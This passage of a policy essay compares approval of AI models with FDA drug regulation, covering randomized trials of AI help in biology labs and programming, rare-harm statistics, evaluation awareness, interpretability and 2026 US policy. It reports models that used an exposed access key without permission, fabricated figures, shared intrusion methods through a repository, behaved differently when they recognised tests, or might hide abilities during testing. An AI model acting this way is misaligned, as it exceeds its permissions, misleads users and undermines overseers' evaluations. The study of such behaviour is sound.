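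He is concerned about what happens when many unexplained systems interact. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used simple rules to price the same biology book. One set its price at 99.83% of its rival's, and the other at 127.059% of the first one's. Each round of changes therefore raised the price by about 27%, and the cheapest copy reached $1.7 million. Testing either rule by itself would not have revealed the problem.

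Zittrain adds that the number of tests needed to find bad interactions grows exponentially with the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs, but 1,013 groups of two or more. Twenty form 190 pairs and over a million groups. Drug combinations multiply in the same way, but doctors manage partly because they know enough about mechanisms to guess which drugs will interfere with each other. Nobody has comparable knowledge of AI systems, so testers have little basis for guessing which combinations are dangerous.

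The precedent from medicine is therefore most useful for a program with one job, such as finding disease in eye scans. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which people use for thousands of tasks that testers did not choose.

### Novices in a laboratory

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, outscore human experts on some biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). This has raised fears that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. A benchmark score is a surrogate endpoint for that danger, because it measures a model's answers rather than what a person can do with them.

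Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured directly how AI models affect novices' performance in laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Everyone had first taken a four-hour course in using AI. Participants then worked by themselves for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model part of the work of making a virus. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

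The participants knew which group they were in, just as the doctors in the streptomycin trial knew which patients were getting the drug. But the staff who judged the results did not know whose work they were seeing, because two couriers had mixed the samples from both groups before handing them over.

| | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
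| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The small difference on the core tasks could easily be chance. The AI group did better on cell culture, and its members got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but no single task showed a statistically significant difference among all participants. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though a modest benefit is most likely.

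The trial was too small, given the success rates it found. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A trial that is too small usually hurts a drug company, because the company must show that its product works. It would help an AI developer trying to show that its model does not help people do harm, because a small trial is more likely to find "no significant difference". A regulator would therefore have to ignore that phrase and ask how large an effect the trial had ruled out. This trial ruled out effects above roughly 2.6 times for a typical task.

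During the study, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, which suggests that some participants did not know how to get good answers from them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since more practiced users or better tools could change it.

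The models also dated from mid-2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight-week trial, and the researchers gave both to the AI group partway through.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organization that tests AI models. METR recruited 16 expert programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed tasks they needed to do, usually fixing a fault or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then chose at random, with equal odds, whether they could use AI for each task.

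Randomizing tasks instead of people meant that every programmer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between programmers could not explain the result. It also meant that 16 people could supply 246 comparisons. The measure was:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time. The programmers predicted −24% and, after the study, estimated −20%, but the measured value was +19%. A task that took two hours without AI would take 1 hour 36 minutes with it by their later estimate, and about 2 hours 23 minutes by the measured value. Among outside experts, economists had predicted −39% and machine-learning researchers −38%.

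The programmers had the same difficulty as the doctors who prescribed Panalba, because they saw how long each task took under only one condition and had to imagine how long it would have taken under the other. They were also experienced people judging their own work, so the result gives reason to be cautious about the testimonials that AI companies and their customers offer as evidence.

The estimated slowdown is less certain than its contrast with people's beliefs. Its 95% interval ran from 2% to 39%, and the programmers reported their own times. They could also choose not to use AI on tasks randomly assigned to allow it, so the trial measured the effect of having access. More than half had never used Cursor, the main AI programming tool in the study, before the trial. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the study as possible causes and found evidence that five contributed to the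 slowdown. Several were specific to experts working on large, mature projects with strict standards, so programmers on unfamiliar or simpler projects might well have saved time.

### When nobody wants to be in the control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In contrast to the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that tasks took less time with AI, by 18% among the returning programmers and 4% among the new ones. Both intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

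METR does not trust these figures, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

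Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the programmer keeps four of those five tasks out of the trial, the remaining six take 12 hours by hand and 11 with AI, a saving of 8%. The tasks in the trial are still assigned at random, and the comparison is still correct for those six, but it misses most of the benefit the trial was meant to measure. METR thinks its estimates understate the speedup and that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, though it calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

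Unlike streptomycin in 1947, AI is plentiful, so anyone who joins a control group gives up something they could use for a few dollars. METR is considering running shorter trials with higher pay, using fixed tasks that programmers cannot select, and assigning each programmer to one condition for the whole trial. The last option would stop programmers from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects that even more of them would refuse to take part. A regulator could have the same problem with any AI product that is already popular, much as the FDA did when doctors would not give up Panalba.

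### What a trial of users leaves out

In both trials, a person did the work and the model gave advice or wrote code on request. Companies now also sell agents, models that can run programs, search the web and use other software with little supervision. Unlike a drug, which does nothing until someone takes it, an agent can cause harm that has little to do with how well it helps its user.

Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a model answering routine questions about earnings in a California county. The model found an exposed access key and used it without permission. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up and presented them as facts from a legitimate source. A trial that compared how fast users worked with and without this model might have counted the task as a quick success.

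Researchers can still run controlled experiments on agents. They could randomly assign the same kinds of tasks to a new model, an older model and a human worker, and count the unauthorized actions in each group. But these actions may harm people outside the experiment, as patients with resistant tuberculosis did when they infected others, and testers have to know where to look for those harmed.

AI systems are also difficult to test because they change quickly. Aspirin is the same compound it was in 1899, so an old trial of it still applies. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and by the end of 2026 OpenAI's latest model was GPT-6.2. A company could keep selling one version unchanged while researchers tested it, if a regulator first decided which changes make a new product. But users would then go without improvements, including fixes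 for known faults.

Trials of older models can still be useful if they show which quick tests predict effects on people. Researchers would need such trials across several generations of models before they could trust a benchmark the way doctors trust blood pressure. Hong and colleagues' result suggests that good scores on biology questions currently overstate how much a model helps a novice.

### Three million harmless sessions

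Some of the harms people fear from AI are rare but very serious. Carpenter and Ezell point out in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that drug approval depends on knowing most of the harms to look for, and on those harms appearing often enough in tests for ordinary statistics to work. Both conditions may fail for the most advanced AI models.

To be 95% confident that a model causes a serious harm in fewer than one session in a million, a regulator would need about three million test sessions without that harm, by the 3/n rule used for drug side effects. If one session were harmful, the total needed would rise to about 4.7 million. With 77 AI users, the laboratory trial could rule out only a harm that affects more than about 1 user in 26.

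A computer can run three million sessions, but no drug company could enroll that many patients. Judging the sessions is harder, because one person working full time would need about 25 years to read them at one minute each. Another AI system could read them instead, but if it missed half of the harmful sessions, testers would need six million apparently harmless ones to support the same claim.

The calculation also assumes that sessions are independent, but sessions with copies of the same model are not. Unlike two patients, whose livers differ, two copies of a model are identical, so a fault that appears in one will usually appear in the other under the same conditions. Suppose testers write 3,000 situations and run each 1,000 times. If the results of runs in the same situation have a correlation of 0.01, a standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (999 × 0.01), or about 11.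 The three million runs are then worth about 273,000 independent ones, enough to rule out only a rate above 1 in 91,000. If every run of a situation ended the same way, the three million runs would be worth only 3,000, and the limit would be 1 in 1,000. Testers therefore learn more from writing new situations than from repeating old ones.

Agents can also influence each other during a test, and statisticians have no simple way to correct for test subjects that cooperate. According to Engadget, OpenAI found that models it was testing had used an internal software repository as a message board, where they shared ways of breaking into computer systems before an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

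Even three million varied and independent sessions would show how a system performs only in the kinds of use that testers had included. Some users deliberately search for inputs that make a system fail. Zittrain describes students at MIT who changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, yet Google's image software identified it as guacamole. Such an input might never occur by chance in a million ordinary sessions, but once someone finds one, anyone can use it against every copy of the model.

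### Models that recognize a test

A pill acts the same way whether or not it is in a trial, though a patient may guess that it is a placebo. An AI model can pick up signs that its abilities or tendencies are being evaluated, and may behave differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Models could already tell tests from real use fairly well in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an experiment in which nine models judged whether 1,000 transcripts came from tests or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

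OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent replies from simulated tools, invented data, and obstacles that seem deliberate. A setting that looks real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

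The most detailed recent figures come from a study that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared how often six models obeyed warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones.

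All six models obeyed warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, though many people would expect a model to behave better when it recognizes a test. Much seems to have depended on what the models inferred the test was about. They obeyed 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about obeying warnings, but 23% of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers caution that they tested only six models and could match test cases with real ones only roughly.

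OpenAI adds that the models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. Such a test can still help a company choose between two models. It is much less useful to a regulator who needs to know how often one model will misbehave, because the rates of misbehavior in the test and in real use may differ by a third of all cases.

Other research disagrees about how much it matters whether models recognize that they are being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that such recognition has already influenced the results of tests of model behavior. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments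 with 37 openly available models, says that researchers should measure recognizing a test separately from acting on that recognition, a distinction that may explain some of the disagreement.

The measurements are also sensitive to method. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that a question that gets one model to reveal its awareness can do little better than chance on another. The source of the real-use transcripts could also change which model ranked highest. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

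A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic says a model could hide a dangerous ability during testing, either because people told it to or to improve its chances of release. Anthropic also thinks its models may recognize tests more often than researchers can detect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

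Drug trials partly solve this kind of problem by hiding treatment assignments from everyone who could act on them. AI testers can try to do the same by making tests more realistic, but OpenAI has found that models can recognize even simulations built from real conversations. Comparing test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is more reliable. But those records exist only after people have started using a model, which is too late to help decide whether to release it.

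### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior from the calculations inside it. It is AI's closest equivalent to the study of a drug's mechanism, and it has one practical advantage. Researchers can record every number in those calculations, while pharmacologists can seldom see what a drug does in a living patient.

Examining a model's internals could help most where its behavior is hardest to trust. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that all the models studied distinguished internally between tests and real use in at least some of their layers, the successive stages of computation. Researchers may therefore be able to detect that a model has recognized a test even when it does not mention this.

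Researchers can also alter a model's internal calculations and observe the effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. By adjusting its internal activity during a test, they got it to behave as it did with real users. Anthropic applied a similar method in its 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of being tested, it misbehaved somewhat more in some tests, so behavioral tests alone had made it look slightly safer than it was.

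Hua and colleagues could check their answer because they had created the hidden behavior themselves. Nobody knows in advance how an ordinary model will behave in real use. An adjustment meant to remove evaluation awareness may also change something else, just as encainide and flecainide did more to the heart than suppress extra beats. If a model misbehaves after the adjustment, researchers have to work out whether the adjustment revealed its normal behavior or caused the misbehavior.

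These methods also require a model's internal data, which companies rarely give to outsiders, so a regulator would often have to rely on the developer's own findings. The FDA at least receives full reports of a company's drug studies and can inspect its files, as it did at Upjohn.

For now, interpretability is better suited to finding reasons to delay a model than to clearing it for release. After CAST, the FDA's advisers voted to restrict drugs that worked like the dangerous ones without waiting for a trial of each. A regulator could similarly delay a model if its internal activity showed that it was concealing an ability or treating tests differently from ordinary use. A model with no such signs would still need testing, because researchers do not yet know how often models whose internal activity looks safe turn out to be dangerous in use.

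## Proposals to approve AI models as drugs are approved

Since at least 2017, lawyers, researchers and company executives have proposed that powerful AI systems should need a government agency's approval before release, much as drugs need the FDA's. They disagree about whether the agency should approve finished products, general-purpose models or the training of new models. According to the most careful comparison with drugs, AI lacks several of the conditions that make drug approval work, though some could develop.

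### The main designs

Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, argued that criminal law and injury lawsuits could not cope with the harms that complex algorithms cause. He proposed a federal agency of experts, independent of politicians, that would review some kinds of algorithms before anyone could distribute or sell them. The developer of a potentially dangerous algorithm would have to show that it was safe and effective for its intended use. Tutt wrote five years before ChatGPT appeared, and his standard suits a program with one purpose better than a model that people use for thousands of tasks.

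At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the emeritus professor Gary Marcus recommended an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would weigh the risks and benefits of deploying AI on a large scale, as Carpenter and Ezell recount. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the same hearing that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (AI Now Institute, *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, 2024). He also wanted each model to pass specific tests before release, with outside experts auditing the results. Unlike Marcus's proposal, these tests covered only dangers, such as a model's ability to copy itself.

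Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop applied the idea of drug approval to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. *Safe before Sale* (2023), their report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew partly on the FDA's rules for medical devices. They wanted developers to prove that a model was safe before selling it, and they wanted regulators to monitor it from before its design until after its release. The companies that deploy a model can also change its risks, so a regulator might need to approve some of their decisions.

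The AI Now Institute, an American research group, convened experts on the FDA, the drug industry and AI, and reached a more cautious view. It thinks FDA-style review fits best at the last stage, when a company turns a model into a product for a particular use. Reviewers can then ask whether the product works and whom it might harm. They cannot do this for a general-purpose model because nobody knows all the ways people will use it. AI Now would still require the developer to document the model and its training data, so that companies building on it could test their own products. It did not endorse a new agency, and many of its experts answered "No, at least not in that exact form" when asked whether the country needed an FDA for AI.

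AI Now also wants regulators to ask for evidence of benefit, as Congress did for drugs in 1962. AI companies prefer red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Red teaming can reveal a danger, but it does not show that the model does what its maker claims.

The most detailed design is Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which borrows mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its procedure for certifying new types of aircraft. It would cover any model whose planned training uses more than a set amount of computing power. The process has four steps:

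1. Before training, the developer needs the regulator's authorization. It must describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities will grow, and show that agreed safety and security measures are in place.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans experiments to meet each one.
3. After training, the regulator checks the results against the list.
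4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card stating the conditions for its release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

Salvador points out that U.S. airlines had only two deaths between 2010 and the time he wrote, while operating over ten million flights a year. But that record depends on pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers as well as on FAA certification. The FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which later crashed twice abroad, killing 346 people.

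Salvador compares the United States in 2024 with the summer of 1937, just before the elixir deaths. An important difference is that in 1937 the government only had to require companies to run tests that already existed. Salvador lists the lack of reliable experiments for AI as a major obstacle, and his most urgent recommendations include better tests and clearer standards for release.

The designs differ partly because they address different harms. A hiring program that rejects good applicants does no harm until an employer uses it, so a regulator can wait to review the finished product. A model that could help someone make a virus is dangerous as soon as a thief can copy it, possibly before its developer has decided whether to sell it. A country that wants to prevent both harms would need to require approval at more than one stage. These proposals all predate the American order and bills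 of 2026.

### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take a further step. That step can come well before sale, as when the FDA decides whether a company may give an experimental drug to people.

Many rules for AI include only part of what drug approval requires. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of very large models to report certain test results, but it did not let officials block a release based on those results. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to check high-risk systems against set standards before deployment. In most cases the company does this check itself, and no official decides whether the evidence is good enough.

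Testing and the veto strengthen each other. A regulator that can refuse a product can also dictate how the company tests it, because a badly designed study will not earn approval. Companies therefore do more tests than they would otherwise choose to do. Most of the cost of approval comes from these tests rather than from the regulator's decision.

Drug companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, because they earn more from new drugs than from old ones and will soon need another approval. The same incentive could be strong in AI, where developers replace their models even faster.

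Carpenter and Ezell ask whether approval could work for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They take no position on whether approval is the best form of regulation even for drugs.

### What makes approval workable for drugs

A drug regulator can identify the product. A molecule is the same in every properly made tablet, so investigators can pool results from thousands of patients. The regulator can also identify the company responsible, because one firm normally sponsors the application and holds the patent.

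Drug regulators know where to look for most of the harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have spent decades measuring how often drugs damage it and what happens to patients afterwards. Reviewers can therefore estimate the risk and compare it with the drug's benefit.

Drug testing is hard to hide. A company must register an experimental drug with the FDA before human trials, and hospitals, statisticians and outside scientists take part in the trials. Selling an unapproved drug on a large scale is also difficult, because insurers will not normally pay for it and licensed doctors control prescriptions. Some products, such as dietary supplements and home-grown cannabis, escape these controls, but they are marginal cases.

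Finally, only a manageable number of companies develop drugs for any one disease. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms, though they say this is unproven.

Law and custom created many of these conditions over time. In 1937 nobody had to tell the government that a product like the elixir existed. Comparing AI today only with the drug industry after decades of regulation would be a mistake.

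### Where frontier models differ

A frontier model is harder to define than a molecule. Another company can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or connect it to software that lets it search the web and run programs, and either change can alter its risks. An AI regulator might have thousands of products to review if it treated every new tool or round of training as a new product, as the 1938 law could treat a change of solvent. But if it approved only the original model, its tests might not apply to the version people use.

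The same problem affects evidence gathered after release. A regulator cannot simply add together two companies' reports of harm from a model, because each company may have modified the model differently. This problem does not arise when two hospitals report liver damage from a drug, since their patients took the same compound.

Most proposals would cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than the largest model then in use had required, so it covered no existing system. AI Now objects that a model's risks also depend on where people use it. Better training methods could also let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold.

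Carpenter and Ezell argue that regulators may be unable to measure the risks of AI. They cite the economist Frank Knight, who described situations in which people know what could happen but not how likely it is. The problem may be worse with AI, because there may be harms nobody has thought of. Red teaming does not solve this, since testers look for faults they can imagine. Similarly, stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testing AI is harder still because some models can detect when they are being tested.

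Despite this uncertainty, Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the strictest rule just because someone can imagine a terrible outcome. A regulator should also consider how people would respond to the danger and what they would lose under the rule.

Another difference is that a model can cause harm before its release. Few people would want to steal a failed drug for another use, but a thief can copy an unreleased model and run it elsewhere. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved models that OpenAI was still testing, also supports controls during development, because a regulator that acted only when a company wanted to sell a model could not have stopped the attack.

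Such controls would require far more oversight than AI companies have had. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and large banks report hundreds of figures to them every quarter. AI companies share much less about their models. Even the FDA struggles to enforce some of its demands. Companies that won approval for new drugs in 2008 had promised to do 85 follow-up studies, but had completed only 26 five years later.

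Training a frontier model in secret would be difficult because it takes large data centers and a lot of electricity. Cloud companies could report unusually large training projects to the regulator. That would work less well if training became cheaper or if developers moved to countries with weaker rules. But Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies did not get regulators to compete by lowering their standards. Europe long demanded less evidence than the United States, then moved closer to American practice.

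They conclude that the two greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules and measuring catastrophic risks, for which regulators have neither large samples nor established warning signs. They add that their analysis is not an "impossibility result", since better tests or a different industry could supply what is missing. American drug law did not require proof that a drug works until 1962, 56 years after the 1906 Act.

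Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could learn from lighter rules, such as requiring companies to register models and report accidents. They admit that this approach has a weakness, because the worst harms might be impossible to undo. The elixir deaths led to a better law, but if the first clear evidence of AI's dangers were an epidemic, improving the rules gradually would be a poor plan. Lighter rules are therefore a sensible way to learn about common harms, but the few models that might cause a catastrophe still need early controls.

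### Whether approval produces knowledge

Supporters of approval often say that it protects people from dangerous products. Kapczynski (2018), in *Dangerous Times*, thinks its more important purpose is to make companies produce evidence that would not otherwise exist, an idea she credits to the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg.

The argument starts with the incentives of a company that holds a patent, which profits from good news about its drug because nobody else may sell it. Bad news costs the company money, so it has reason not to look for any. A rival could run a trial to show that the drug was harmful, but it would pay the whole cost while every other competitor shared the benefit. The FDA changes these incentives by keeping the drug off the market until the company has tested it properly.

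This explains why doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a use that the FDA has not approved, but the company may not promote that use without new evidence. The rule makes more sense as a way to get companies to run trials, which they can afford and individual doctors cannot. If the government only wanted to protect patients, it would make little sense to ban the advertisement but allow the prescription.

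The FDA also checks the evidence. It examined 74 studies of antidepressants and judged 38 (51%) positive. Medical journals published 51 of the studies, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive. A doctor who read every published study would have thought much better of the drugs than the FDA's reviewers did.

The painkiller Vioxx shows the limits of drug approval. Scientists at its maker, Merck, worried early on that it might harm the heart, but the company designed none of its approval studies to find out. Vioxx was on sale from 1999 to 2004, and the decisive evidence came when Merck sought approval for another use and had to run new studies. The approval process had produced evidence on the questions Merck was required to answer, which for years did not include whether Vioxx harmed the heart.

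AI Now applies Kapczynski's argument to AI and broadens it. It credits the FDA with improving public understanding of "how drugs work", and suggests that a similar agency could make AI less opaque. Kapczynski's case is mainly about whether drugs are safe and effective, and an agency can learn a great deal about both without learning anything about how the drugs work.

The history of drugs gives little support to the broader claim. The FDA approved metformin and most of the nervous-system drugs in the study of labels without an established mechanism. John Vane explained how aspirin works, though no regulator required him to.

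Approval does produce some mechanistic evidence. FDA reviewers look, for example, at animal studies and at how the body absorbs and removes a drug. Nobody can observe how much companies would have learned about the same drugs without the FDA. But companies probably produce mainly the evidence the rule requires, and since 1962 that has been chiefly evidence of outcomes.

An AI approval rule would therefore probably produce test results rather than explanations. A regulator that wanted explanations would have to ask for them or reward them. The FDA's one-trial policy rewards them to some extent, since a company that understands its drug well may avoid a second trial. An AI regulator could similarly ask for fewer tests of a model whose behavior the developer can explain. That would be risky at present, because nobody knows how far to trust such explanations.

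Better test results would still be valuable, but AI companies may have less reason than drug companies to pay for them. A patent gives a drug company many years to recover the cost of a long trial. A developer that replaces its model within months would prefer a cheap benchmark to an eight-week trial with people. The regulator would have to specify which kinds of tests it accepts, or it could receive a lot of weak evidence.

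The incentives also differ, which weakens the case for approval. Outsiders can test a released model for much less than a drug trial costs, so they can find some of its problems without a regulator's help. But they usually cannot test it before release, and they seldom see its training data or internal calculations. The strongest reason for government power is therefore to obtain evidence that only the developer has.

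Even when a regulator sees that evidence, the public may not. In *The Big Data Regulator Rebooted* (2021), Morten and Kapczynski argue that the FDA should disclose much more of its confidential data on drugs. Researchers who reviewed the flu drug Tamiflu needed four years and a public campaign to obtain its full trial results, and then withdrew their favorable conclusion. Disclosure is harder for AI in one respect, because developers can train their models on the answers to any test questions a regulator publishes. The regulator might therefore have to publish the results and keep some of the questions secret.

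### Delay and the alternatives to approval

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson oppose licensing and call an FDA for algorithms a "regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". They fear that it would make the United States lose its lead in computing. The history of drug regulation gives them some support, since the 1962 law probably reduced the number of new drugs.

Delay could matter more for AI than for drugs because models become outdated quickly. If a developer finishes a better model every six months and each review takes six months, the public will always be one model behind. Most users would lose little, because they would still have the previous model. The delay would be more serious for researchers who needed the new model to develop a medical treatment, or for anyone exposed to a fault that it corrected.

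A regulator could shorten the wait by reviewing a model while the developer trains it, as Salvador proposes, and by exempting most models. Tutt wanted to require approval only for certain classes of algorithm. But a regulator can safely exempt a model only if it can tell that the model is harmless without a full review, and the tests for that are also immature.

Opponents also say that courts can deal with AI by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Lawsuits have the advantage that nobody has to predict the harm. But people who sue must show what injured them, and Kapczynski points out that they may have no evidence if the company never looked for it. Nearly 30,000 people made legal claims over Vioxx, and much of the evidence they needed came from studies done under FDA oversight. Lawsuits would also do little to deter a disaster so large that the company could not pay for it. Carpenter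 and Ezell add that drugs are subject to both approval and liability, so a government does not have to choose between them.

The legal scholar Richard Epstein has proposed another alternative, in which the FDA would lose its power to ban drugs and would compete with private organizations that rate them. Kapczynski replies that a private reviewer cannot demand a company's unpublished data or order another study. The same objection applies to voluntary AI audits, because an auditor who depends on the developer for access may see only what the developer chooses to show.

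### Large firms and their influence

Licensing could protect the companies that already lead the industry. AI Now, which generally favors stronger regulation, concedes that the FDA's requirements reduce competition among drug companies. It also notes that Microsoft, one of the leading AI companies, lobbied for AI licensing.

This objection is awkward for supporters because approval may work best when there are few companies to watch. A government that created a more competitive industry would also make its regulator's job harder.

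Requiring approval for only the largest training projects would hurt small firms and competition much less than requiring it for every product. According to *Certified Safe*, training one of the most capable models already cost more than $100 million in 2024, so $5 million of testing would add less than 5%. For a small company that spent $50,000 adapting an existing model, the same tests would cost 100 times as much as the adaptation. Small companies could also reuse the original developer's test results if the law required the developer to share them.

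Large firms may also gain influence over the regulator. AI Now cites an estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, though that figure is more accurate for its work on human drugs than for its whole budget. The FDA negotiates with the industry over how it will use the fees and reports back on whether it met its deadlines. Officials also move to companies they regulated. Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA.

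An AI regulator could have a further conflict of interest if it rented computers for its tests from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which also sell AI products. Congress could reduce these problems by paying for the agency and its computers with public money, but that would be expensive. The FDA's budget was $7.2 billion in 2024, while the Federal Trade Commission, which has done much of the government's work on AI and consumer protection, had $430 million in 2023.

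### Control over speech

The developer of a language model could argue that a regulator was controlling what the developer published, and the First Amendment to the United States Constitution limits the government's power over speech. AI Now compares a developer's choices about training data and forbidden answers with social media companies' decisions about users' posts. Courts often treat those decisions as editorial.

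Drug companies have already used free-speech arguments against the FDA. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the government could not make it a crime merely to promote an approved drug for an unapproved use. In 2015 another court protected a company's truthful claims about such a use. *The Lochnerized First Amendment and the FDA* (Kapczynski, 2018) opens with a warning from a Supreme Court dissent that "speech is everywhere" in economic life. If every rule that affects speech were suspect, little regulation would survive. In *Dangerous Times*, she worries that judges would replace the FDA in deciding what is true about a drug, without the agency's data or expertise.

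AI Now suggests that a regulator might be safer controlling the sale of a product than its marketing. This would help with advertising, but not if the standard for approval were about speech. While testing whether a model helps a novice grow a virus or breaks into computers without permission measures a dangerous ability, testing whether its political answers are accurate or balanced would let officials decide which opinions a popular product could express.

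Some proposals come close to that. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell wanted FDA-style oversight of algorithms to protect the "political health of society", and Salvador includes misinformation among the dangers of frontier AI. The speech objection is strong against approval standards based on such goals, but much weaker against standards limited to a short list of physical and computer-security dangers. The case for acting before release is also strongest for those dangers.

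Congress would need to write that list, or the power to make it, clearly into law, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The FDA had been able to define "adequate and well-controlled" studies itself and defend that definition in court. A new AI agency with an equally vague instruction to keep models safe could spend years in court over what "safe" means.

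## The 2026 United States order and bills on AI models

In 2026 the White House and Congress took up the comparison between AI models and drugs. In May a senior official said models might have to be proven safe before release, but the order President Trump signed four weeks later made government review voluntary. Members of Congress then proposed measures ranging from temporary halts to a permanent ban on the most advanced systems. None had become law by mid-November.

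### From Hassett's remark to a voluntary order

That spring Anthropic revealed that its model Mythos was very good at finding weaknesses in computer networks, and gave only a few large companies access. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the White House was studying an order on such models. He wanted them "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports.

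Hassett spoke only about safety, not about requiring developers to show that their models were useful, so his comparison fits the 1938 drug law better than the 1962 one. It was unclear whether he meant a legal requirement. The Commerce Department already ran a voluntary testing program, which Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined the day before, and the White House did not immediately say whether the order would go further.

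Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but postponed the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* attributes the delay to fears about American competitiveness and says the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

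Accounts differ on how much else changed. Mitchell describes the May version as broader than the signed order, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two "nearly identical". If Lennett is right, the White House had dropped mandatory approval within about two weeks of Hassett's remark.

### What the order does

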